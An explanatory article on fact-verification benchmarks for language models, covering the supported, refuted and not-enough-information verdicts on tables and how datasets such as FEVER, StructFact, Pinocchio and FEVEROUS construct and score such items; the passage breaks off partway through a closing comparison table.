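# Testing whether language models answer from the data they are given: supported, refuted and not-enough-information verdicts on tables and records

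## Claims, tables and the three possible verdicts

Fact verification means deciding whether evidence supports a claim. Journalists and auditors do it by hand. Researchers also build tests, called benchmarks, to measure how well computer programs do it. Each test item pairs a claim with some evidence, the program returns a verdict, and the researchers compare it with the verdict they count as correct, called the gold label. Most of these programs are now language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it.

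Many of these benchmarks allow three verdicts. The evidence may show that the claim is true (supported), show that it is false (refuted), or be insufficient to decide (not enough information, or NEI). Some researchers use the labels "entailed" and "contradicted" instead, and some turn each claim into a yes-or-no question and speak of factual and non-factual answers.

The evidence can be ordinary prose, but much of what people want to check is in structured data, which *Do Large Language Models Know about Facts?* (2023) describes as facts stored in tables, lists or databases. Tables differ from prose in ways that matter to a language model. *Reasoning Factual Knowledge in Structured Data with Large Language Models* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) points out that a table mixes words, numbers and dates, that its rows can be reordered without changing any fact, and that some cells may be empty.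 A model usually receives the table as one long string of text, so it also has to work out which number belongs under which heading.

### A table of four clubs

Here is a small invented table of football clubs. The cities are real and the clubs are not.

| Club | City | Founded | Stadium capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harbour Athletic | Lisbon | 1904 | 31,000 |
| Northgate Town | Leeds | 1921 | 18,500 |
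| Millfield | Lyon | 1899 | |
| Vale Rovers | Cardiff | 1936 | 24,000 |

Four claims, checked against this table and nothing else, come out as follows.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Millfield is the oldest of the four clubs. | Supported | 1899 is the earliest founding year. |
| Northgate Town's stadium holds more than 20,000 people. | Refuted | It holds 18,500. |
| Millfield has the largest stadium of the four. | NEI | Millfield's capacity is missing. |
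| Lisbon is the capital of Portugal. | NEI | The table has no information about countries or capitals. |

The claim about Lisbon is true and well known, but the verdict is still NEI because the table doesn't establish it. If the model were given an atlas instead of the table, the same claim would be supported. The verdict on the claim about Millfield's stadium also depends on the evidence. The table would support the claim if the blank cell contained 45,000 and refute it if the cell contained 12,000. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) write an item as a claim *c* with a set of evidence *E*, and treat NEI as a property of the pair (*c*, *E*) rather than of the claim alone.

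Some claims can be decided even when a relevant cell is blank. "Vale Rovers has the largest stadium of the four" is refuted whatever Millfield's missing figure is, because Harbour Athletic's 31,000 exceeds Vale Rovers' 24,000. To use the not-enough-information verdict correctly, a model must therefore check whether the claim could be either true or false given the evidence, not just whether a cell is blank.

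NEI also differs from abstention, in which a model gives no verdict. NEI is a verdict that the table has too little information to support or refute the claim, and that verdict can be wrong.

A model needs the third verdict when its data can settle only part of a claim. On August 11, 2025, US President Donald Trump said that Washington had "41 homicides per 100,000 people", "No. 1" as far as anyone could find in the world, and used the figure to justify sending the National Guard into the city. Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues (2026), in *CLAIMDB*, a benchmark of claims about large databases, note that anyone can check the claim against a single file of crime incidents published by the city's police. Suppose a newsroom gives a model only that file. Combined with a population figure, the file yields a homicide rate that can confirm or correct the 41, but it cannot settle the world ranking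 because it has no data on other cities. A model that may answer only "true" or "false" would have to guess at the ranking, and the newsroom would read the guess as a finding from police records. If the model can also answer "not enough information", the newsroom knows to look for more data.

### From "don't know" to "not enough information"

The not-enough-information verdict is older than automated fact-checking. It comes from the study of textual entailment, or whether one piece of text follows from another. In the mid-1990s, the FraCaS Consortium wrote a collection of short inference problems, each with one or more premises and a question. In *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*, MacCartney counts 346 problems. The answer is "Yes" in 52%, "Don't know" in 27% and "No" in 9%, and the rest have more complicated answers.

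Two of the problems use the same two statements, with premise and question swapped. The first says that an Irishman won the Nobel prize for literature and asks whether an Irishman won a Nobel prize. The answer given is "Yes". The second says that an Irishman won a Nobel prize and asks whether an Irishman won the one for literature. The answer given is "Don't know", because the premise doesn't specify the field. W. B. Yeats did win the literature prize in 1923, but, as in the Lisbon case, the answer has to come from the premise alone.

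In the early Recognizing Textual Entailment challenges, a series of competitions for computer systems, systems could answer only yes or no. Voorhees (2008), in *Contradictions and Justifications*, explains that "no" covered both texts that contradict a statement and texts that merely fail to establish it. The third challenge, in 2007, therefore offered an optional task with the answers YES, NO and UNKNOWN. Its organisers wrote, on a page hosted by the Stanford NLP Group, that they wanted to push systems towards "more precise informational distinctions". The next challenge adopted the three-way scheme.

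Systems of the day did badly at this task. Across twelve sets of submitted answers to 800 pairs of texts, they recognised half of the entailments and 61% of the unknowns, but only 12% of the contradictions. The 61% overstates their ability, since some used UNKNOWN as their default answer. The human results are more relevant to later work. Two annotators judged every pair independently and disagreed on 136 of them. In 125 of those, one annotator had chosen UNKNOWN, so they rarely confused "follows" with "contradicts" and mostly differed over how much information a text must contain to settle a question.

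The same unclear boundary appears in the much larger collection that made "neutral" the standard name for the third label. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed crowd workers the caption of a photograph and asked for three new captions: one definitely true of the photo (entailment), one that might be true (neutral), and one definitely false (contradiction). For "Two dogs are running through a field", their examples were that there are animals outdoors, that some puppies are running to catch a stick, and that the pets are sitting on a couch. The collection has about 570,000 labelled pairs. When other workers re-labelled a tenth of them, agreement was lowest on neutral, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.60, against 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would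 give.

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) brought the NotEnoughInfo label to large-scale fact-checking. Its annotators wrote 185,445 claims from Wikipedia sentences and labeled each one Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo. Systems tested on FEVER had to find the relevant text in Wikipedia, whereas the entailment tasks supplied it. A claim was therefore NotEnoughInfo if nothing in Wikipedia settled it. These claims had no evidence passage attached, so anyone training a model on them had to supply one. In a benchmark built on a single table, the label covers far more claims because a table contains far less information than an encyclopedia.

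Thorne and colleagues were also stricter about background knowledge. Bowman and colleagues had told their workers to use the caption and what they knew about the world. The entailment challenges relied on what Voorhees calls "ordinary understanding", which includes common background knowledge. In the FEVER guidelines, Thorne and colleagues told annotators not to use their own knowledge. Their example pairs the claim "Shakira is Canadian" with a sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer. They wanted the verdict NotEnoughInfo, because a person can hold two citizenships and the sentence does not rule out a Canadian one, though many readers would call the claim refuted.

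No benchmark can exclude background knowledge entirely, since reading a table requires some. For example, the table lists Harbour Athletic's city as Lisbon but doesn't name the country. Given the claim "Harbour Athletic plays in Portugal", an annotator relying on ordinary understanding would probably mark it supported, while a strict one would mark it NEI. Neither would be mistaken. Each benchmark has to set its own convention for how much background knowledge to allow, and some disagreements between a model and the gold label come from that convention rather than from misreading the table.

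### Grounding, stored knowledge and hallucination

A model can reach a verdict by reading the evidence or by recalling stored knowledge from training, which papers often call parametric knowledge. Grounding means basing the answer on the evidence given. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets a strict standard for it. Every informative claim in a response must rest on the contents of the prompt, and the model must not use outside knowledge, even where that knowledge conflicts with the document.

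How well a model recalls facts is a poor guide to how faithfully it uses a document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored fifteen models from that year on grounding, which means basing a long answer on a given document, and on closed-book recall, which means answering factual questions without a document. OpenAI's o3 came fourth on recall and second to last on grounding, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came ninth on recall and second on grounding. The two tests differ in difficulty and format, so their raw scores can't be compared, but these differences in rank are large.

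The two routes correspond to two senses of the word "hallucination". In one, a hallucination is a statement that is false about the world. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the word this way, for plausible falsehoods, but note that it is also commonly used for output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. The review *Hallucination to Truth* (2025) covers both senses, under the headings of factuality and faithfulness. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the training data or the input, and treats falsehood as a separate problem. In one of its examples, a document states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, and a model is asked where the games took place according to the document. If the model answers Paris, the answer is true about the world but still counts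 as a hallucination, because it is inconsistent with the input.

In the club table example, an answer can be a hallucination in either sense without being one in the other. A model that marks the Lisbon claim "supported" makes no false claim about Portugal, but it attributes to the table a fact that isn't there. If the table misprinted Vale Rovers' founding year as 1963, a model that repeated 1963 would be grounded in the table but wrong. Benchmarks with an NEI verdict mainly test for hallucination in the second sense, answers that the evidence does not back. They catch falsehoods about the world only where the evidence is correct.

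### Recall, precision and F1

To see how verdicts are scored, suppose a model checks ten claims. Four have the gold label supported, two refuted and four not enough information (NEI). Each row below shows the model's verdicts on the claims with one gold label.

| Gold label | Answered supported | Answered refuted | Answered NEI | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supported | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
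| Refuted | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| NEI | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |

The model is right on six of ten claims, an accuracy of 60%. To see how it handles NEI in particular, take the four claims that really are NEI. The model found two, so its recall for NEI is 2/4, or 0.50. Then take the three claims it called NEI. Two of those were right, so its precision is 2/3, or 0.67. F1 combines the two numbers in a harmonic mean:

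F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean here is 0.57. It stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model cannot make up for very low recall with high precision.

F1 can still mislead. A second model that answers NEI to every claim without using the table also has an F1 of 0.57 for NEI. It finds all four NEI claims, for a recall of 1.00, and four of its ten answers are right, for a precision of 0.40. Its failure shows only in the results for the other two labels, where it gets nothing right.

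An early published experiment found the opposite pattern, with a method that seldom answered NEI. *Language Models as Fact Checkers?* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT, a language model from 2018, could check FEVER claims closed-book. The method hid the final name in each claim, let BERT fill the gap from stored knowledge, and used a small trained classifier to compare the completed sentence with the original. It found 92% of the supported claims but only 15% of the NEI claims (precision 0.58, F1 0.24). BERT nearly always filled the gap with some word, which may be why NEI verdicts were so rare. Overall accuracy was 49%, compared with 33% for guessing and 48.8% for the FEVER organisers' baseline, which searched Wikipedia for evidence before answering.

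## "What does the table say?" and "Is it true?" are different questions

Deciding how much background knowledge to allow is part of choosing which task to test. Researchers use the labels supported, refuted and NEI for three different tasks, and the same claim and table can have a different correct verdict in each.

In data-only checking, the model decides whether the table alone settles the claim. In mixed checking, it decides whether the claim is true and may combine the table with stored knowledge. In closed-book checking, it also decides whether the claim is true, but without a table.

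### Six claims under three tasks

Suppose the football clubs in the earlier table are real and the table has one misprint, which dates Vale Rovers to 1936 instead of 1926. Suppose too that the model has stored every fact it needs for the mixed and closed-book tasks. Bold marks a verdict that differs from the data-only one.

| Claim | Table | World | Data-only | Mixed | Closed-book |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
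| Harbour Athletic dates from 1904. | Supports | True | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Vale Rovers dates from 1936. | Supports | False | Supported | **Refuted** | **Refuted** |
| Vale Rovers dates from 1926. | Contradicts | True | Refuted | **Supported** | **Supported** |
| Northgate Town's stadium holds more than 20,000 people. | Contradicts | False | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted |
| Lisbon is the capital of Portugal. | Does not settle | True | NEI | **Supported** | **Supported** |
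| Leeds is the capital of England. | Does not settle | False | NEI | **Refuted** | **Refuted** |

The tasks' verdicts differ in four of the six rows. In the two Vale Rovers rows, the misprint causes the difference, and the mixed verdict depends on an extra rule for whether a model that recalls 1926 and reads 1936 relies on its memory or on the table. The grid assumes that it relies on its memory, which is correct here. If its memory were less reliable, relying on the table would be the better policy.

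Most benchmark builders avoid this problem by using tables they believe to be correct. With a correct table, the two tasks give different verdicts only on claims the table doesn't settle, where the data-only verdict is always NEI. So if a benchmark doesn't make clear which task it sets, the ambiguity mostly affects its NEI label.

The mixed and closed-book columns match only because this model has all the background knowledge it needs. A model with no knowledge of the clubs or geography should answer NEI to all six claims in the closed-book task. In the mixed task, it could use only the table, so its best verdicts would be the same as in the data-only task.

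Under Qiu and colleagues' definition, NEI is a property of a claim and its evidence together. The definition therefore fits data-only checking but not the other two tasks, which also depend on what the checker already knows. For those tasks, giving each claim one gold label in a benchmark means assuming some fixed amount of that knowledge.

### StructFact

*StructFact* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives a model structured data and a yes-or-no question about it. The benchmark has 13,407 questions, up from 8,340 in the 2024 version. Its tables come from four older datasets (FEVEROUS, TabFact, SQA and ToTTo) and from Wikipedia pages the researchers collected. It also includes lists and knowledge graphs (which store facts as links between named things).

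Twelve students of English wrote new questions or converted existing ones. In an example Huang and colleagues give in the 2024 version, the students converted an open question about which country won no gold medals at the 1984 Olympics, with the answer Colombia, into a question about whether Colombia was one of the countries without a gold. For data that needed new questions, the students wrote one for each of five task types and scored them from 1 to 10 on clarity, correctness and fit to the task. The researchers kept questions that had a correct answer and averaged above 7 on the other two criteria.

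| Task type | Questions | Gold label NEI | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic calculation | 2,742 | 69 | Is the white blood cell count in a lab report within the normal range? |
| Geography-time reasoning | 3,431 | 112 | Is Washington, D.C. closer than New York to the US capital of 1792? |
| Multi-hop reasoning (joining facts from several places) | 3,394 | 79 | Is the Eiffel Tower in the host city of the 2024 Olympics? |
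| Composition understanding (complex layouts, missing values) | 1,632 | 24 | Is Joe Biden's running mate in 2024 Kamala Harris? |
| Combining structured and unstructured data | 2,208 | 69 | Could nuts be the cause of the allergy? |

The options are Yes, No and Not Sure Enough, which stand for factual, non-factual and NEI. The gold label is Yes for 6,643 questions, No for 6,411 and NEI for 353, or 2.6%. (The paper prints 5,411 for No, but its own rows add up to 6,411.)

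To test the labels, the researchers split the students into three groups, and each group checked 500 random questions from another. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two parties, averaged 0.92, and Fleiss's kappa across all the groups was 0.83. Both are high, but a random 500 questions would contain only about 13 labeled NEI, so the figures mostly reflect agreement on yes and no. The students could also have agreed because they shared an unwritten way of treating outside knowledge.

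The instructions to the models don't make the task any clearer. Both versions of the paper quote the same instruction in an appendix: "Please response with 'Yes', 'No', or 'Not Sure Enough'". The full prompts in the final version begin "Given a question and related structured data, please provide your answer". Neither wording restricts the models to the data. In the 2024 version, Huang and colleagues wrote that they prompted models to answer "based on the provided data", but the instruction they quote doesn't include that phrase, and they removed it from the corresponding sentence in 2025.

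The only prompt that explicitly specifies a source is the one for a separate test without the data, which begins "Use your knowledge to answer the following question". (In that test, the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, the best of the ten models, fell from 65% to 47%.) Someone who saw both prompts might infer that the ordinary one rules out stored knowledge, but a model receives only one at a time.

The name of the third option, "Not sure enough", is also a problem because it describes the model's confidence, while NEI describes the evidence. A careful reader can be sure that a table doesn't settle a question, and a model can be unsure of an answer that the table does settle, for instance because the arithmetic is long. One variant of the prompt asks for this option "if you cannot determine the answer", which comes close to inviting the model to abstain.

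Three of the benchmark's own examples show how the gold labels treat outside knowledge.

| Question | Data given | Data-only | Mixed | Gold label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is Harris Biden's running mate in 2024? | An election table with "N/A" for a missing value | NEI | Yes or no, depending on the date | Not Sure Enough |
| Could nuts be the cause of the allergy? | A shopping receipt | NEI | Yes | Yes |
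| Does the Khotan Mosque date from 1870, and is it in Khotan, Xinjiang, China? | A table with the mosque's name, "1870" and "China" | NEI | Yes | Yes |

Anyone who followed the campaign could answer the running-mate question from memory, because Harris was on Biden's ticket until he left the race in July 2024. The gold label is based only on the table, where that information is missing. The allergy question requires general knowledge. A receipt can show that someone bought nuts, but the reader must already know that nut proteins can cause allergies. Huang and colleagues chose the example to illustrate this. So the running-mate label fits data-only checking, and the allergy label fits mixed checking.

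A finer rule might reconcile the two by letting a model use general knowledge, such as that some people are allergic to nuts, but not particular facts, such as who ran with whom. "Ordinary understanding" meant something similar in the early entailment challenges. But the mosque question breaks this rule, because the location of Khotan is a particular fact, and the prompts don't contain such a rule.

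The mosque question also shows that scoring can reward a model that misdescribes the table. Huang and colleagues print the answers of three models. Two of them, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2-7B trained to follow instructions and a model from OpenAI, pointed out that the table doesn't place the mosque in Khotan, Xinjiang, and answered NEI. The gold label is yes, so both answers count as wrong. The base version of Qwen2-7B answered yes, which counts as correct, but it wrongly explained that the data mentions Khotan, Xinjiang.

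One example can't show how often this happens, but in all five task types the ten models on average chose NEI more often than the annotators did. Huang and colleagues interpret this as caution, like people's hesitation to commit themselves. Some of the extra NEI verdicts may instead come from data-only checking on questions with mixed labels.

### Pinocchio and the meaning of NEI without evidence

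The phrase "Not Sure Enough" goes back to Pinocchio, a closed-book benchmark. *Do Large Language Models Know about Facts?* introduced it in 2023 and appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024. The paper's lead author, Xuming Hu, is also a senior author of StructFact. The two benchmarks have the same answer options and nearly the same instructions, so StructFact in effect adds a table to a closed-book question.

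Pinocchio has 20,713 questions from existing fact-checking datasets. They include 3,332 from FEVER and 3,944 from FEVEROUS, a similar dataset whose evidence includes tables as well as sentences. Ten students rewrote the claims as questions and supplied the labels. The models received the questions without the evidence. Hu and the other authors note that the original datasets usually label a claim by its evidence, whereas in Pinocchio "we only need to judge the factuality of the question".

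For supported and refuted claims, removing the evidence usually does little harm to the label, because a claim that Wikipedia supports is normally true. NEI is different. It is the label of 1,110 of the FEVER questions, 250 of the FEVEROUS questions and 3,608 questions overall, or 17% of the benchmark. In FEVER the label meant that Wikipedia did not settle the claim. Once Wikipedia is out of the picture, it is hard to find a good meaning for it:

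- It might mean that nobody knows the answer. But a fact can be missing from Wikipedia and still be easy to find elsewhere.
- It might mean that the model doesn't know the answer. In that case the correct label would differ from model to model, and a benchmark couldn't fix it in advance.
- It might keep its old meaning. A closed-book model would then have to recall what an encyclopedia left out some years ago, which is a strange thing to test.

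In an example from the FEVER guidelines, the sentence supplied as evidence didn't rule out the claim "Shakira is Canadian". If that claim moved to a closed-book test with its "not enough information" (NEI) label, a model that knew Shakira's citizenship would answer no and be marked wrong. If all the NEI labels in the FEVER questions carried over unchanged, a model that knew the truth of every claim and always answered yes or no could score at most 67%. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, the best of the models at the time, scored 54%. With unchanged labels, the gap between that score and 100% would overstate how much the model had left to learn.

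The students may have corrected some labels as they rewrote the claims. Two authors checked 210 questions and judged 92.4% of the labels correct. When the students re-labelled each other's questions, they agreed 85.6% of the time. Neither figure is specific to NEI.

The evidence also carried information about time. Some of Pinocchio's questions come from VitaminC, a dataset built on edits to Wikipedia, in which an outdated version of an article can refute a claim that the updated version supports. A model that sees neither version can't tell which one the label is based on. The prompt asked models to "show your evidence", although they had received none.

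Pinocchio's prompts contained no tables, so its results can't show how well a model reads a table it is given. *Do Large Language Models Know about Facts?* concludes that models have limited ability to extract knowledge from tables, and reports that GPT-3.5-Turbo did about 5.5 points worse on questions whose original evidence included them. But the model may have stored fewer facts of the kind found in tables, or those questions may have been harder.

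### FACT-AUDIT

*FACT-AUDIT* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses a single prompt for several of these tasks. It also replaces the fixed list of questions with programs, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that write the test as it runs. The programs generate claims, check their quality and send them to the model under test, which returns a verdict and a justification. An evaluator program grades each response from 1 to 10, and another program uses the grades to write new claims aimed at the model's weak points.

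Each claim comes in one of three modes. In the claim mode, the model gets only the claim, so the task is closed-book. In the evidence mode, it also gets passages presented as coming from Wikipedia. In the "wisdom of crowds" mode, it gets a simulated social media discussion of the claim.

The model gets the same prompt each time, which is to verify the factual accuracy of a statement "based on the claim itself, or an attached evidence set", or on a conversation. The prompt doesn't rule out using stored knowledge when evidence is present, so the evidence mode can be data-only or mixed. The conversation mode is almost necessarily mixed, because posts from strangers are clues that a checker has to weigh against other information.

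The evaluator compares the response with a reference answer, also written by GPT-4o, and may give no more than 3 points if the verdict is wrong or the justification is poor. Lin and colleagues report the share of responses with 3 points or fewer. They call it the "insight mastery rate", but "failure rate" is clearer because lower is better. Over the whole test, GPT-4o had the lowest failure rate of the 13 models, 12.0%, followed by Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B at 16.0%. Meta's Llama 2 13B was among the worst at 57.3%. The researchers also ran each mode separately for three of the models.

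| Failure rate by mode | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim alone | 23.1% | 48.9% | 68.8% |
| With evidence | 10.6% | 20.8% | 38.2% |
| With a conversation | 15.4% | 39.6% | 45.3% |

All three models failed most often when given only the claim and least often when given evidence, as one would expect. The gaps are large, but they don't cleanly measure what the evidence contributes, because the programs generate claims as they run instead of using the same set in all three modes.

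The justifications help explain the failures. One claim was that bamboo can grow up to 35 inches in a day. GPT-4o correctly called it factual but wrote that 35 inches is 91 centimetres, when it is 88.9. A test of verdicts alone would have missed this error.

Lin and colleagues report separately how often a correct verdict came with a poor justification. Such cases account for 8.8 points of GPT-4o's 10.6% failure rate when it was given evidence, and wrong verdicts for only about 2. For Llama 3.1 8B given only the claim, wrong verdicts account for about 46 points of a 69% failure rate.

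Even so, the grade doesn't measure whether a model used the evidence. The evaluator's instructions list correctness, relevance, soundness and completeness, and a model that ignored the passages and recalled the facts could do well on all four. Three human annotators also reviewed a sample and found only 90% of the reference answers acceptable and 87% of the evidence up to standard. GPT-4o's failure rate with evidence is about the same as the share of faulty reference answers, so some of those failures may come from faulty reference answers.

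### The case for mixed tasks, and their cost

There is a good argument for letting a model use knowledge from outside the table. A lab report in StructFact lists a white blood cell count of 15,000 and a normal range of 4,000 to 11,000, so the data alone are enough to conclude that the count is too high. Without the range column, the data-only verdict would be NEI, but any doctor would still call the count high, and a patient who asked a model about the report would want to know that.

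People who check facts for a living also combine sources, as they would have to for the Washington homicide rate.

Huang and colleagues make this argument more generally. They think a model should use general knowledge to work around the gaps and terse headings in real tables, without inventing false values. They also found that models did relatively well on the task types that involve gaps or accompanying text, which they attribute partly to the models' commonsense knowledge. If they are right, that knowledge is a useful skill, but part of a StructFact score measures it rather than the ability to read the data.

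As a result, nobody can trace a wrong verdict to one cause. Suppose the gold label for the shortened lab report is No, meaning that the count is outside the normal range, and a model answers "not sure enough". It may have misread the count, or it may not have learned the normal range. It may also have learned the range but used only the table because it interpreted the task that way. The first problem calls for practice with tables, the second for more medical knowledge, and the third for one more sentence in the prompt, but all three produce the same score. Nobody can trace a correct verdict to one cause either, as the mosque question showed.

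This matters most when someone wants to apply the score to other data. Wikipedia tables cover subjects that a model has probably met in training, so stored knowledge can make up for poor reading. It helps much less with a company's sales records or a patient's file. A model that does well on the public tables could therefore do badly on private data, and a score that mixes reading with stored knowledge would do little to reveal this.

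Whether a model should answer from the data alone or also use general knowledge depends on what the model is for. Test builders can state the rule in the prompt, as Jacovi and colleagues do when they require answers to rest on the document alone. Test builders can also give two gold labels to any question for which the two rules give different answers. The allergy question would be NEI from the receipt alone and Yes with general knowledge, and a model would have to give the right verdict under each instruction.

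## How benchmarks produce claims that the data cannot settle

Builders who choose data-only checking still need items whose correct verdict is NEI, and those are harder to produce than the others. Given a table of football clubs, an annotator can write a supported claim by putting an entry into words, and can usually turn it into a refuted claim by changing a name or a number. An NEI claim can't be taken from the table in this way, so someone has to write a claim that goes beyond the evidence or pair an existing claim with evidence that isn't enough to settle it.

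Either method can let a model identify the not-enough-information (NEI) claims without working out what the evidence establishes. If these claims are vaguer than the others, or come with shorter evidence, the model can learn to recognize them by that difference. Researchers call this a shortcut. Which shortcuts a model can use depends on the NEI construction, the method used to produce the NEI items.

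### Leaving the label out

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) avoided the problem in *TabFact* by using only two labels. They paid crowd workers to write true statements about 16,573 Wikipedia tables and then to rewrite true statements as false ones, producing about 118,000 statements in all. The table had to clearly support or contradict each statement, with "no middle ground". According to a footnote, they dropped a neutral label because workers agreed too little on it and easily confused it with the refuted label.

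It is easy to confuse "refuted" with "not enough information" (NEI) when checking a claim against a table. Suppose someone claims that a league has a club from Porto, and the table lists only clubs from Lisbon, Leeds, Lyon and Cardiff. A reader who assumes that the table covers the whole league will call the claim refuted, and a reader who doesn't will call it NEI.

TabFact's annotators agreed well using two labels (Fleiss's kappa of 0.75), but training on TabFact doesn't require a model to identify claims that a table has too little information to settle. The lack of a third label may be one reason StructFact, which draws on TabFact, has so few not-enough-information (NEI) questions.

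### Writing claims that go beyond the table

Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *INFOTABS*, argued that a test of reasoning over tables needs the third label. They showed each worker an infobox, the summary table beside a Wikipedia article, and asked for one sentence that was true given the table, one that was false, and one that might or might not be true. The 23,738 sentences divide almost equally among the three labels. When other workers re-labelled the development and test items, Cohen's kappa was between 0.74 and 0.80, so people can agree fairly well on the three labels, at least when each sentence was written to fit one of them.

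Some of the neutral sentences are borderline. The infobox on dressage, an equestrian sport, has the entry "Individual and team at international levels". The sentence "A dressage athlete can participate in both individual and team events" counts as neutral, presumably because the entry doesn't establish that one rider may enter both, though many readers would call the sentence supported.

The easiest way to write a neutral sentence is to offer an opinion or mention something that isn't in the table, and Gupta and colleagues found that the neutral sentences tended to do this. A model can sometimes recognise such a sentence without the table. Their language models trained on the sentences alone reached up to 63% accuracy on the development set, where guessing gets 33%. Their best model with the tables reached 78%, so the wording alone gave about two thirds of the advantage over guessing. These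 figures cover all three labels, and neutral sentences were about as hard for the models as the others, so the true and false sentences must also have contained cues.

Language models can now write not-enough-information (NEI) claims. Theologitis and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 write them about concepts missing from a database, imagined events and matters of opinion. Claims of the last two kinds are often recognizable from their wording alone.

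### Finding evidence for claims that have none

FEVER's annotators altered sentences from Wikipedia, for instance by making them more general or more specific. Wikipedia neither supports nor refutes some of the resulting claims. Five people labelled each claim in a sample of 7,506, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.68.

These claims had no evidence attached, so Thorne and colleagues tried two substitutes when training a model on them. One was a sentence picked at random from all of Wikipedia, and the other was a sentence from the page that a search program ranked closest to the claim.

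When Thorne and colleagues supplied the evidence, their stronger model got 88.0% of verdicts right after training with random sentences and 80.8% after training with sentences from the nearest page. When the system had to search for its own evidence, training with the nearest page did slightly better, at 52.1% against 50.4%. The scores were 32.6% for the nearest page and 23.5% for random sentences when a supported or refuted verdict counted only if the system also found the right evidence.

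Thorne and colleagues traced the reversal to the NEI claims. A search nearly always returns something related to the claim. The model trained on random sentences had seen NEI claims only beside unrelated text, so it took related but uninformative text as support or refutation.

The same problem came up with tables. In *SemEval-2021 Task 9*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) describe SEM-TAB-FACTS, a competition they organised using tables from scientific articles. The training data had 4,506 statements written by crowd workers and 179,345 that a program generated from templates. None was labelled "unknown", the competition's name for NEI, but 93 of the 556 development statements and 131 of the 653 test statements were. Wang and colleagues say that three of them corrected and labelled the development and test statements by hand, but they don't explain how the unknown ones were produced.

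Competitors therefore had to create their own examples of the third label. The organisers' baseline did this by pairing each table with statements about other tables, much like FEVER's use of random sentences.

On average, the systems officially entered in the competition recognised only 43 of the 131 unknown statements, calling 72 supported and 16 refuted. They called only 5 of the other 522 statements unknown. They had the most trouble with unknown statements that shared words with the table.

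### Taking evidence away

A more demanding construction starts with evidence that settles a claim and removes part of it. What remains is still about the right subject.

*FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021) used this method to make up for a shortage. Its 87,026 claims rest on sentences and table cells from Wikipedia. Annotators had to mark the most relevant information they could find even for NEI claims, so a model can no longer infer the label from missing evidence. The wording of the claims also revealed little about the label: a model given only the claim got 58% right, compared with 56% for always answering "supported". For FEVER, Aly and colleagues cite a similar test that reached about 62%, compared with 33% for guessing.

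But only 5% of the claims were NEI, and only 3% of those in the training set. Aly and colleagues therefore made extra NEI training items by taking claims whose evidence combined sentences and table cells, and deleting a sentence or a whole table from that evidence. On the development set, this raised their model's F1 for NEI from 0.09 to 0.34, while its F1 for each of the other labels fell by only 0.01.

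The FEVEROUS annotators had trouble with NEI too. Their overall agreement (kappa) was 0.65, and in a third of the disagreements one of the two annotators had chosen NEI. Agreement rose to 0.92 when both had marked identical evidence. Much of the trouble therefore came from searching Wikipedia, which annotators don't need to do when a benchmark supplies a single table.

Aly and colleagues also changed which claims count as NEI in FEVEROUS. They thought FEVER's NEI verdict on "Shakira is Canadian" was "rather forced and unnatural", and told annotators to mark a claim refuted if it would mislead someone who had seen the evidence. Under that rule, the Shakira claim is refuted. A model that learned FEVER's convention perfectly would get such claims wrong in FEVEROUS.

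For the SEM-TAB-FACTS competition, Müller, Eisenschlos and Krichene (*TAPAS at SemEval-2021 Task 9*, 2021) compared deletion with random pairing on tables. They trained five models to guess which columns held the evidence for a statement, then deleted one of those columns. They always kept the first column because it usually names the rows. On the development set, 87% of the columns the models picked contained evidence. The method produced 651 new not-enough-information items.

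| Source of NEI training items | F1 on the test set (three labels) |
| --- | --- |
| None (the system never answers NEI) | 60.6 |
| Deleted columns only | 62.4 |
| Random pairs only | 66.6 |
| Both | 67.7 |

Random pairs helped more than deleted columns. This seems to contradict the lesson from FEVER, but the comparison isn't a fair test of the two ideas, because there were only 651 deletions to learn from, some of them mislabeled, and the unknown statements in the test may have resembled random pairs.

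Even with both sources, the system recognised only 35 of the 93 unknown statements in the development set. One it missed was "The lowest Factor 8 is 0.027". The statement fits its table in nearly every other respect, but the table has columns for Factors 1 to 5 and none for Factor 8.

Müller and colleagues point out that deletion also produces wrong labels, because a refuted claim can stay refuted after it loses some of its evidence. In the football table, the claim that Vale Rovers has the largest stadium remains refuted after Northgate Town's capacity is deleted. Starting from supported claims is safer because every part of a supported claim needs evidence, while one contradicted detail is enough to refute a claim.

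Deleting data can also leave a blank cell. If every NEI item has one and few other items do, a model can learn to answer NEI whenever a cell is blank.

*Fact checking with insufficient evidence* (Atanasova et al., 2022) tested whether fact-checking models noticed when parts of otherwise valid text evidence were removed, as Qiu and colleagues describe it. TrustDABench, a 2026 benchmark, applies the idea to data by deleting fields.

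The datasets differ widely in how many NEI items they ended up with.

| Dataset | Supported | Refuted | NEI | NEI share | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEVER | 93,367 | 43,107 | 48,971 | 26% | kappa 0.68 |
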